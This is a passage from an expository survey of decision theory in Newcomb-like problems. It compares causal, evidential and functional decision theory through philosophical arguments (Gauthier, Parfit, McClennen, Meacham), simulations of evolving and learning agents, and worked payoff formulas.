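A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result. Followers of CDT always take both boxes, so P(A(CDT) = 1) is 1. Followers of EDT take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, so P(A(EDT) = 1) is 0. This gives:

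E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1))

Let Δ be the effect of the theory on the chance of a two-boxing prediction:

Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1)

Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves x − zΔ. CDT therefore does better than EDT exactly when

Δ < x/z

With the standard prizes, the threshold is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.001. If the predictor expects two-boxing from 90% of CDT's followers and 10% of EDT's, the effect is 0.8, and EDT is ahead by $799,000. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, CDT is ahead by $1,000. EDT can come out ahead even when the predictor relies almost entirely on age and education, because an effect of one percentage point puts EDT's followers $9,000 ahead.

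The same threshold determines whether a follower of EDT takes one box in the first place. She does so if

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

The left-hand side is the difference between how often the predictor expects two-boxing from people who two-box and from people who one-box. It measures how closely acts and predictions are associated, while Δ measures how much theories influence predictions. If the predictor looks only at education, and education happens to be a good guide to what people choose, the association could be 0.8 while Δ is zero. Followers of EDT would take one box, and the policy-maker would have done better to teach CDT. This is the same situation as Greene's forecast from before the agent's birth.

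A defender of EDT could object to the beliefs Sjölander gives a follower of EDT in this case. The association comes from the population before the policy, when people with different educations chose differently. Once everyone follows EDT and takes one box, education no longer affects what people choose. Sjölander notices something similar about the smoking lesion problem. In his model, the theory and the agent's beliefs settle what followers of EDT and CDT do, so the gene can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory. A follower of EDT who knew about the policy might therefore stop treating her choice as evidence about her education, just as defenders of EDT say she should stop treating it as evidence about her genes.

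### The assumptions and personal decision theory

Sjölander proves more general results by assuming that the followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities they need to apply it, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. The second assumption would fail if, for example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy. If both assumptions hold, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, including EDT.

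Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption whenever the theory influences the prediction. Whatever the agent does, the theory then affects how much money she gets by affecting what is in the box. This is why CDT can lose there even though Sjölander has proved that it beats EDT elsewhere.

To compare theories in Newcomb's problem, he still assumes correct beliefs. He also assumes that if two theories recommend the same act to everyone, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing under either. This serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's requirement that payoffs depend only on choices, since it stops the predictor from favouring one theory over another that recommends the same act. The comparison of EDT and CDT then covers every theory that recommends one-boxing to everyone or two-boxing to everyone.

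A theory could also tell people to choose at random. Suppose that it has them take both boxes with probability p, and that the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability q(p). The average payoff is

xp + z × (1 − q(p))

Raising p increases people's average winnings as long as q(p) rises at a rate below x/z. If q(p) is p², for instance, then under the best theory people take both boxes one time in 2,000 and average $1,000,000.25, 25 cents more than they would get by always taking one. They could average more with a cruder predictor. If it predicted one-boxing for everyone who was at least as likely to take one box as two, people who took both boxes half the time would average $1,000,500.

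Sjölander also introduces his own theory, personal decision theory, which tells each agent to choose the act that would be best for her. He defines CDT as choosing the act that would have the best average result if everyone in the population performed it. Suppose that smoking would make 60% of people better off and the other 40% worse off. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and 40% of them make the wrong choice, whereas nobody makes the wrong choice if everyone follows personal decision theory. Given his two assumptions, Sjölander proves that no theory does better than personal decision theory by his metric.

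The proof gives followers of personal decision theory much more information than followers of CDT. To satisfy the assumption of correct beliefs, each of them must know exactly how every act would turn out for her, including whether smoking would give her cancer, while followers of CDT need only know the population's averages. Most causal theorists would let an agent use whatever she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some of them already meant this by CDT, although he found no clear statement of it. In Newcomb's problem, followers of both theories take both boxes and get the same average payoff.

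### The policy-maker and the agent

A policy-maker can use E(U(d)) to decide what to teach, but someone facing the two boxes already has a theory, and changing it now will not affect the prediction, even if the theory influenced it earlier. In Joyce's version of the problem, the psychologist makes his forecast on Friday and his offer on Monday. A policy that takes effect on Thursday could change the forecast. If its effect on the forecast is 0.8, it should promote EDT, which would leave people $799,000 better off than CDT. A policy that takes effect on Sunday is too late to change the forecast and should promote CDT, which would leave people $1,000 better off than EDT. Sjölander's model lets the theory influence the prediction, so it describes the Thursday policy. An agent answering the psychologist on Monday is in the position of the Sunday policy-maker.

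The two viewpoints can also differ because the policy-maker advises everyone at once. Sugden illustrates this with a footballer who has to pass the ball left or right while a teammate decides which way to run. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. The coach tells them both to choose right, since that is the best thing for them to do together. The first player, who wants to know what he should do by himself, answers that right is a good choice for him only if his teammate chooses it too, and that the coach has given neither of them a reason to expect this from the other.

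On the football pitch, the disagreement disappears once each player trusts the other to follow the advice, because going right is then best for each of them. In Newcomb's problem, it remains even if everyone has learned to take one box and the predictor has filled the boxes accordingly, because each person could still get another $1,000 by taking both. The policy-maker has a good reason to teach people to ignore the extra money, but it isn't obvious that a person who cares only about her own money and can no longer affect the prediction shares that reason.

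In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz considers which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to do well over its whole life. He accepts that the engineer should count the effects of the agent's dispositions, including their effects on which decisions it will face. As in the case of the stock-trading agent and the virus, a blackmailer rarely contacts people he expects to refuse, so refusing can be a good disposition to build in. But if he demands only $1 and will ruin anyone who doesn't pay, then among the people he does contact, those who pay fare better than those who refuse.

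Schwarz would rather compare theories by how well their followers do in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test than selfish followers of FDT, but admits he can't prove his test is the better one. His test resembles Greene's trial of acts because it ignores any influence a theory has on which problems people face.

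He also observes that an engineer can protect an agent from blackmail without changing its theory. She could build a vengeful follower of CDT who would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay him. Blackmailers would avoid this agent too. Greene and Sjölander both compare theories for agents with given goals, so they would miss this solution, even though it might leave the agent with just as much money.

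One of Schwarz's examples shows the difference between a policy for one person and a policy for everybody. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live a miserable life than not exist, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have them.

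If the policy-maker could make only the man follow FDT, she would make him miserable with no benefit, because his father has already had him. If she could impose a theory on every generation, FDT might be the better choice, since it would lead the father to have the son. By Greene's standard, the son's theory gets no credit for the father's decision, which came before the son was born. Sjölander's metric can't determine which policy the son should care about, and his model leaves out interactions between agents.

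### Which performance should count?

Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly say that followers of FDT get more utility than followers of the other theories. The philosopher William MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that they mean different things by this in different places. Sometimes they compare the winnings of people who follow each theory, and sometimes the average people would get if they faced the same problem many times. They also appeal to success in "fair" problems, and to how well an agent would do in worlds other than her own.

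MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind the theory that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime. This would make FDT a decision procedure, a set of instructions for people to use. He takes EDT and CDT to be criteria of rightness, which define what makes an act right. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules such as keeping the queen back early in the game. A procedure can therefore do well without being an account of what makes a choice correct, so comparing it with EDT and CDT by lifetime results would be a mistake.

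He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and would not resemble any of the three theories. Nobody could carry out the calculations these theories require for every decision, so people rely on rough rules that take less time. Greene can accept this, because he treats decisions under limited time and ability as a separate subject with its own trials. Such a trial would specify a set of problems, a level of ability and a time limit, and compare the theories by their weighted averages. The winner might well be a collection of rough rules. But this makes it harder to move from a result about ideal agents to advice for a person whose time and ability are limited.

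MacAskill also considers which theory he would want his own child to follow, a question that Yudkowsky and Soares had raised. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. That hope is reasonable if following EDT would be a sign that she doesn't have the gene, but it doesn't support EDT in Greene's trial, because adopting the theory would not remove the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares invited this confusion between good news about a theory's followers and good effects of the theory by saying that it would be "great news" to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT.

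The researcher Abram Demski answered MacAskill with a more exact measure, which he thinks FDT's supporters should use. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he would judge a policy by its expected utility before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objected that this would favor bad choices. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tried both and found that I prefer hummus. Avocado is still the better choice by my earlier beliefs, which are the ones this measure uses. Demski replied that his measure ranks policies, and that even by my earlier beliefs, the policy of choosing whichever sandwich I turn out to prefer does better than always choosing avocado.

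Demski's measure handles the sandwich case, but it has a consequence that is harder to accept in MacAskill's main example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it expected her to take the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box, but FDT recommends taking the left one.

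By Demski's measure, taking the left box is the better policy. Someone with that policy keeps her $100 and almost never finds a bomb in the box, while someone with a policy of taking the right box pays $100 every time. Her death would have to be as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion before paying had the better average outcome. Demski accepts this result because he thinks one should evaluate agents by how they do in the whole set-up that leads to the choice. MacAskill finds it absurd because the agent can see the bomb. He holds that anyone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one with the highest payoff.

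Greene's method does not necessarily support taking the left box. If the predictor died before the agent was born, her theory had no influence on the forecast, and changing it now could only determine whether she burns or pays $100. But if the predictor ran the simulation later, after she could have adopted a theory, a trial comparing theories would favour one that recommends the left box.

MacAskill suggests that we can judge acts and agents separately by asking which of each would have the best expected effects. On his view, it can be best to be the sort of person who refuses to pay blackmailers even when paying one is the right act. He could accept every result of Greene's trials, for acts and for theories, but he would reject Greene's further claim that the rational act is the one that the most successful theory recommends.

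## Simulated and learning agents that face predictors

A few researchers have simulated agents and predictors on a computer, whereas Greene's trials are thought experiments. In some of these programs, agents inherit a decision theory and leave more copies of themselves if they earn more. In others, agents start without a theory and learn from what they earn.

### Breeding followers of CDT and FDT

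The evolutionary approach began with a theoretical model in Albert and Heiner's (2001) *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, in which predictors meet players at random and can see which of two types each player is. One type accounts for her own predictability when she calculates expected utility and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. In the journal version, Albert and Heiner (2003) concluded that evolution favours the one-boxing type, and that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation. Many two-boxers already accept that it is better to be the one-boxing type.

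In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated evolution among agents facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The program started with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT, and ran for 100 generations. In each generation, every agent faced the predictor 100 times. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% of the agents a new type at random, to imitate mutation.

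Before choosing, each agent gives off a signal about what it would do if it saw both boxes full. The predictor reads the signal correctly with probability α, which was 0.99 in the main run, and fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the small prize. Topper thinks people give off such signals too, since poker players can gain by watching an opponent's face.

The small prize L was 1,000 and the large prize H was 10,000. Average winnings per round are then:

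Agents that would leave the small prize: αH + (1 − α)L = 9,910

Agents that would take both prizes: (1 − α)(H + L) + αL = 1,100

FDT recommends leaving the small prize here, and CDT recommends taking both prizes. FDT's followers took over so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when Topper started with only followers of CDT and the first followers of FDT arose by mutation.

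Topper then ran the simulation six more times, for 500 generations each, with random prizes between 1 and 1,000,000 and a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1. FDT quickly dominated in three of the six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689. When the predictor is too unreliable for the given prizes, FDT recommends taking both, so its followers behave like CDT's and neither group has an advantage. By Topper's formulas, leaving the small prize yields more on average if the accuracy α is above H/(2H − L), where H is the large prize and L is the small one. This threshold is about 0.53 with the original prizes, but 0.67 if the small prize is half the size of the large one.

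Topper wanted to settle the matter empirically instead of by philosophical argument, but a reader can work out the winner from the two formulas before the first generation plays. An agent with no decision theory, programmed to leave the small prize whenever it saw two full boxes, would have done as well as FDT's followers in the main run. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, but EDT's followers would have earned the same as CDT's in this game.

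The results of another of Topper's games depend more on how the agents are programmed. Everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the best guess is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper has CDT's followers ignore each other when they forecast the average, on the grounds that they consider their own guess independent of the others. They guess 23.68, while FDT's followers guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But someone who thinks she has no influence over other people's guesses can still forecast them. Topper admits that the CDT players' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow", and their poor results tell us little about CDT.

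### An agent that knows how the predictor works

A more recent experiment uses a predictor that reads the agent's policy, including any probabilities in it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. Such an agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without giving each a probability. It rates each policy by its expected payoff under the hypothesis least favourable to it, and follows the policy with the highest rating.

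In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box always holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random whatever the policy. The agent gets $10 whenever the forecast is one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its average payoff is

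10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

A higher p raises the average payoff if 20α is greater than 11, so one-boxing earns more than two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. This is Sjölander's x/z threshold with these prizes. At exactly 0.55, every policy averages $5.50. At 0.9, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2.

The agent followed the formula. Over 1,000 rounds at each level of accuracy, it took one box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, and earned the highest average payoff available.

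Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperformed "classical decision theory agents", but they didn't run any such agents in this game. They relied on the familiar point that followers of CDT miss the larger prize. They also accept that a follower of EDT would take one box, so she would earn as much as their agent. They object that she would take one box for the wrong reason and may choose badly in similar problems.

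The agent also didn't learn anything, because the program gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. With the whole set-up known, the least favourable hypothesis is the true one, so an ordinary agent that compared policies by their average payoff would have made the same choices. One-boxing won because the forecast depended on the policy and the agent's calculation took this into account.

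Aryal and colleagues did compare their agent with classical learners in games without a predictor. In one game, the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In a risky world, the machine that usually gives the higher reward can also take away 1,000 points. When the world was risky 99% of the time, classical learners that started by giving a risky world a 1% chance had a catastrophe rate of about 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A classical learner that started with the right probability and always chose the machine that currently looked best did just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When the world was nearly always safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost it points. Its median shortfall from the best possible play was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the better classical learner.

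### Whether rewards teach an agent to take one box

An agent that knows nothing about the predictor could still learn from experience. It can record what followed each choice it made, though not what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that repeats the choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that this agent ends up following EDT.

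He calls the proof trivial. Over many rounds, the average reward after an act approaches the expected reward given that act, which is what EDT's formula calculates. If Newcomb's predictor foresees 90% of choices correctly, one-boxing will have the higher average reward in the agent's records. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early experiment, similarly found that standard learning programs settled on the act with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. This way of learning also has EDT's weakness, since an agent that used the pooled records of many people would give up gum in Yudkowsky's abscess example.

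Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied programs that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, usually take the act with the higher estimate, and sometimes try the other. In their game, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. The predictor doesn't foresee the particular act. It knows how likely the learner is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The average rewards work out as follows:

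| Learner's chance of one-boxing | Reward after one-boxing | Reward after two-boxing | Reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

At every stage, two-boxing gives a reward 5 higher than one-boxing, so the learner two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's overall reward falls. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time for a reward of 5, when it could have had 10 by always taking one.

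Bell and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other act would do better than the ones the policy picks. If a learner of this kind keeps trying every option, though less and less often, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. A learner that stops experimenting early can keep taking one box and collect 10 a round, because it never finds out that taking both would have earned 15.

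The two results are compatible, because Oesterheld's agent can face a different predictor. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem. With their prizes and 90% accuracy, one-boxing would average 9 and two-boxing 6, and the same learner would learn to one-box. They consider their own predictor more realistic for AI systems, since someone with access to a program's code might know its probabilities without knowing what it will do next.

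The learner takes both boxes against that predictor, even without a causal model, because once its policy is fixed, its choice in any one round is no evidence about what is in the box. An evidential theorist who knew her own policy would take both boxes for the same reason.

The programmer also decides what the learner assigns values to. If the learner recorded the average reward of each policy instead of each act, it would find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, and it would learn to take one. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including those by Oesterheld and by Albert and Heiner, usually assigned values to policies or to whatever else the agent chose. Researchers who use agents that learn from rewards therefore still face Greene's choice between testing acts and testing theories.

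Bell and colleagues give a practical example of the same choice. A company tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat the car the same either way. The careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the company makes all its cars drive carefully. Once other drivers know this, they cut in front of the cars, journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test couldn't show this because it measured the effects of careful acts rather than those of a careful policy that other drivers knew about.

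When an overseer rewards an agent, the overseer's decision theory can matter as well as the agent's. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who scores it on the expected value of what it did. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that value, and whether the agent's behaviour fits the overseer's theory or its own depends on the situation.

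### When the payoffs change as agents adapt

A simulation of Newcomb's problem mostly repeats what its author could have worked out beforehand. Simulations can be more informative when an agent's success depends on what other agents do, or when an agent has to learn a policy that looks good in theory.

In Topper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 7 each, and two who defect get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each player receives a signal of the other's type. FDT's followers cooperate only if they are confident enough that they are playing each other. They always defected when the signal was right 60% of the time or less. They began to take over when it was right about 65% of the time.

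When Topper gave CDT a large initial majority, FDT took over only when mutation was switched on. Without mutation, CDT's followers continued to outnumber FDT's by about nine to one. Topper reports that FDT's followers started cooperating with each other when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they defected, as CDT's followers did, and earned no more than them, so they needed mutation to increase their numbers. A comparison of two large, established populations would not have shown this.

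Learners can also fail to reach the best policy even when it is ratifiable. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's probabilities but not which city she will choose. The agent does best by going to each city half the time. A learner that always picks the city with the higher estimated value, apart from occasional experiments, never chooses evenly between them, so it can't settle on this policy. A learner whose probabilities change gradually with its estimates can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Simulated learners of this second kind reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

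Bell and colleagues prove that in one artificial game with three options, even the more gradual learners almost never settle on the only ratifiable policy, because they move away from it whenever they come close. This result is a practical difficulty for causal theorists who recommend settling into an equilibrium.

They suspect that the same learners never settle in a version of rock, paper, scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. An agent that always played rock would always draw and score 0, while one that chose evenly among the moves would average −3. But a learner that mostly plays rock discovers that paper wins, and once it mostly plays paper, that scissors win. In simulations with the simpler learners, these swings continued and grew longer.

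## Whether a disposition worth having makes the act rational

A trial or simulation can show that people disposed to take one box end up richer than people disposed to take both. A causal theorist can accept this and still advise someone standing in front of the boxes to take both. Using the result to advise that person to take one box requires a further premise, that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, Richard Chappell describes this as a common background assumption on the forum. Several philosophers had already built theories of choice on a similar premise. They disagree about when the disposition has to be worth having, and their theories fail in different cases.

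### Gauthier's harvest

David Gauthier used the premise to argue that it is rational to be moral. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the main argument of Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. People who are disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition get the most out of dealing with them, so it is rational to acquire that disposition. Once someone has it, acting on it is rational, even when she could gain by breaking her word. Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximiser. On his account, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition.

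In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) explains the idea with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together, but the neighbour will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care what happens to him. Once he has helped her, returning the favour would only mean extra work for her. If she chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, she won't help. The neighbour can work this out, so they both harvest alone.

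Suppose a woman could get a man's help by sincerely assuring him that she will return it. An insincere assurance won't work, because she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity. But if she expects to act rationally, she can't sincerely say that she will do something she knows she will have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that she has misunderstood her reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The best one she can choose is to give the assurance and then honour it. Giving a sincere assurance and later breaking it would be even better for her, but she can't choose that combination, because someone who plans to break her word isn't sincere.

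A critic might say that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do the way her abilities do. A rational person uses her reasons to choose among all the acts open to her. If she follows those reasons perfectly and still expects to do worse by her own aims than she might have done, he thinks the account of her reasons must be flawed.

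Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, shows that the harvest is a predictor problem. The neighbour wants to know what the farmer will do, and doesn't care about her present disposition for its own sake, since she might lose it before his crops are ripe. Greene supposes that the neighbour's help is worth $1,000,000 to the farmer, that returning it would cost her $1,000, and that he predicts her choice correctly 90% of the time. Farmers who would return the help then average $899,100, and those who wouldn't average $100,000. By the time the farmer has to decide, she knows whether her neighbour has helped her, so she is in the same position as someone who can see into both of the predictor's boxes.

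Gauthier himself applied his idea to predictors in a 1988–89 paper, *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor*. Greene restates the general proposal in terms of plans: an agent should do A at time t1 if, at some earlier time t0, following a plan that involves doing A at t1 maximises expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the best plan depends on the time at which plans are evaluated. Before the forecast, the best plan is to take one box, since an agent who will follow it will probably find the box full. After the forecast, the best plan is to take both boxes and get the extra $1,000. The proposal doesn't specify which time to use, so it doesn't determine what the agent should do.

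### When a disposition has to be useful

Derek Parfit thought that no choice of time would suit Gauthier's purposes. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two men on a desert island who can't hide their intentions from each other. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

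Parfit discusses three versions of the premise, each of which Gauthier accepted or might accept. The table shows what each version implies in the coconut case and in a Newcomb problem where the agent made herself a one-boxer before the forecast because she expected to profit from being one.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent... | The coconut | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
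| acquired it because she reasonably believed that this would make her life go better | Refuse, and die | Take one box |
| still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better | Hand it over, unless the disposition did more good earlier | Take one box |
| has reason to believe that having it now is making her life go better | Hand it over | Take both boxes |

According to Parfit, Gauthier at first accepted that the man should refuse and die. He later moved to the second version, on which nobody has to stick with a disposition known to have made his life worse. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't started to ignore threats. Acquiring the disposition has still made his life go better on the whole, so the second version implies that he should let himself be blown up. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach,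 so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It is hard to see why he should die for a disposition just because it once saved his life.

The third version avoids this result, but it would defeat the purpose of Gauthier's theory. Being trustworthy helps the farmer while she is seeking her neighbour's help. When the time comes to return it, she would be better off if she lost the disposition just long enough to break her word, so the third version allows her to break it. It also recommends two-boxing, because a disposition to one-box can do no more good once the predictor has made its forecast. A theory that supports one-boxing on the basis of dispositions has to assess the disposition at an earlier time, when it was still useful.

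Gauthier might say that the man on the island can't overcome his disposition, and that it makes no sense to call an act irrational if he couldn't have done anything else. Parfit replies that a person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but his own desires or dispositions stopped him. The strength of the man's disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his act rational. Gauthier would find this hard to dispute, because he relied on much the same idea when he denied that being rational limits what the farmer can do.

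By 1994, Gauthier had given up part of the premise. He had previously argued that if intending to retaliate was the best way to prevent a nuclear attack, then retaliating would be rational, even though he conceded that it would be pointless and suicidal. On his later view, as Greene summarises it, following a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The farmer's assurance passes this test, because she is better off returning her neighbour's help than she would have been harvesting alone. A failed threat of retaliation doesn't, because the threat has gained nothing and carrying it out adds a further loss.

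On Gauthier's later view, an agent who committed to one-boxing before the forecast should keep to her plan, because it leaves her far richer on average than she would have been without it. But Greene objects that the view does badly in predictor problems that involve threats, such as the one in which a researcher blackmails the stock-trading agent with a computer virus. Once the virus is out, carrying out a plan to refuse would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made the plan, so on Gauthier's view it should pay. The researcher can foresee this and will release the virus.

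Gauthier accepted that his account had limits of this general kind. He wrote that because people deliberate at different times, no way of relating their reasons to their aims will ensure that acting on those reasons always makes their lives go as well as possible. He had criticised the orthodox account of reasons for failing to ensure this, so by that standard his own account is at best an improvement on the orthodox one.

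### McClennen's resolute chooser

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen tied the value of a plan to the moment when the agent adopts it. A resolute chooser who sees that a plan is the best one available resolves to follow it, and she later carries it out even if another act then looks better. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor in time.

If a resolute chooser hears about Newcomb's predictor before it makes its forecast, she sees that one-boxing is the better plan, resolves to do it, and usually gets the million. In the standard version of the problem, however, the agent learns about the predictor only when she is offered the boxes. She has made no resolution, and it is too late to influence the forecast. Under McClennen's theory, she should therefore take both boxes, and she does no better than a follower of CDT.

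The same thing will happen in any predictor problem that the agent doesn't anticipate. Greene cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou for the point that, in general, a rule requiring an actual commitment will sometimes do worse than one based only on what the agent would have committed to. Gauthier's later view seems to have the same weakness, because an agent who never adopted a plan can't compare having adopted it with not having adopted it. In a footnote that Greene quotes in his dissertation, McClennen left open whether agents should consider what they would have resolved if they had thought about the matter earlier, but he didn't develop the idea.

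Bermúdez (2010) raises a difficulty that applies even when the agent has had plenty of warning. He argues that resolute choice seems compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. Someone considering both the forecast and the choice can see that resolute people do better. But the agent at the boxes has only the choice left to make, and keeping her resolution costs her $1,000.

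### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) proposes a theory on which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they never had the chance to bind themselves. He developed it in response to a defence of CDT and EDT by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had shown that both theories can lead an agent into a disaster she foresees.

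In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. The utility she gets from each piece equals its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden and she will lose 10 units of utility. One more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

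If Eve could irrevocably bind herself to a plan, CDT and EDT would both let her commit to stopping after finitely many pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her problem is her inability to bind herself, not a fault in the theories. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and that how well a theory does there is irrelevant to how it does in this one. He would accept their defense if every theory led agents like Eve to disaster, but he can describe one that doesn't.

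The theory ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem that the agent might face, where a decision problem includes what she believes at the time. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here CS is the strategy, w ranges over all the ways the world might be, and u(w) is the utility of w. ic(w : CS) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy, according to her initial credences. Meacham thinks it best to take these as the credences she should have if she had no evidence. The colon can stand for either an evidential or a causal supposition. In any situation, the agent should do what the strategy with the highest total assigns to that situation.

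The theory doesn't require her to have made plans or to have willpower. She can also use what she has learned, because the best strategy will usually assign different acts to different beliefs. Some people have objected to Meacham that she should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current credences, since that is the view he rejects. He would rather judge a decision theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct, so he has to count any strange advice from his own theory against it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treats intuitions about what is reasonable as weak evidence.

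He admits that the theory can give bad advice. A woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends that she go. The advice is bad because the theory assesses each strategy as if she were certain to follow it throughout.

In Newcomb's problem, the theory's recommendation depends on how we read the colon. On the evidential reading, one-boxing strategies have the higher expected payoff, so the agent takes one box. She would also leave the $1,000 if she could see into both boxes, which Meacham lists among the theory's counterintuitive results. Greene's more serious objection is that, on this reading, the theory would have her give up smoking for nothing in the smoking lesion problem, because a strategy of abstaining is evidence that she lacks the lesion even if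 she has no other evidence.

If we adopt the causal reading to avoid this, the agent has to know whether the forecast is still to come. Greene imagines a predictor that makes its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. Adopting a one-boxing strategy before then could influence the forecast, but adopting it afterwards could not. The agent is supposed to evaluate strategies as if she had no evidence, so she doesn't know the date. Let q be her initial probability that it is before noon on that day. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing gains $799,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't. One-boxing is therefore the better strategy if

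q × $799,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

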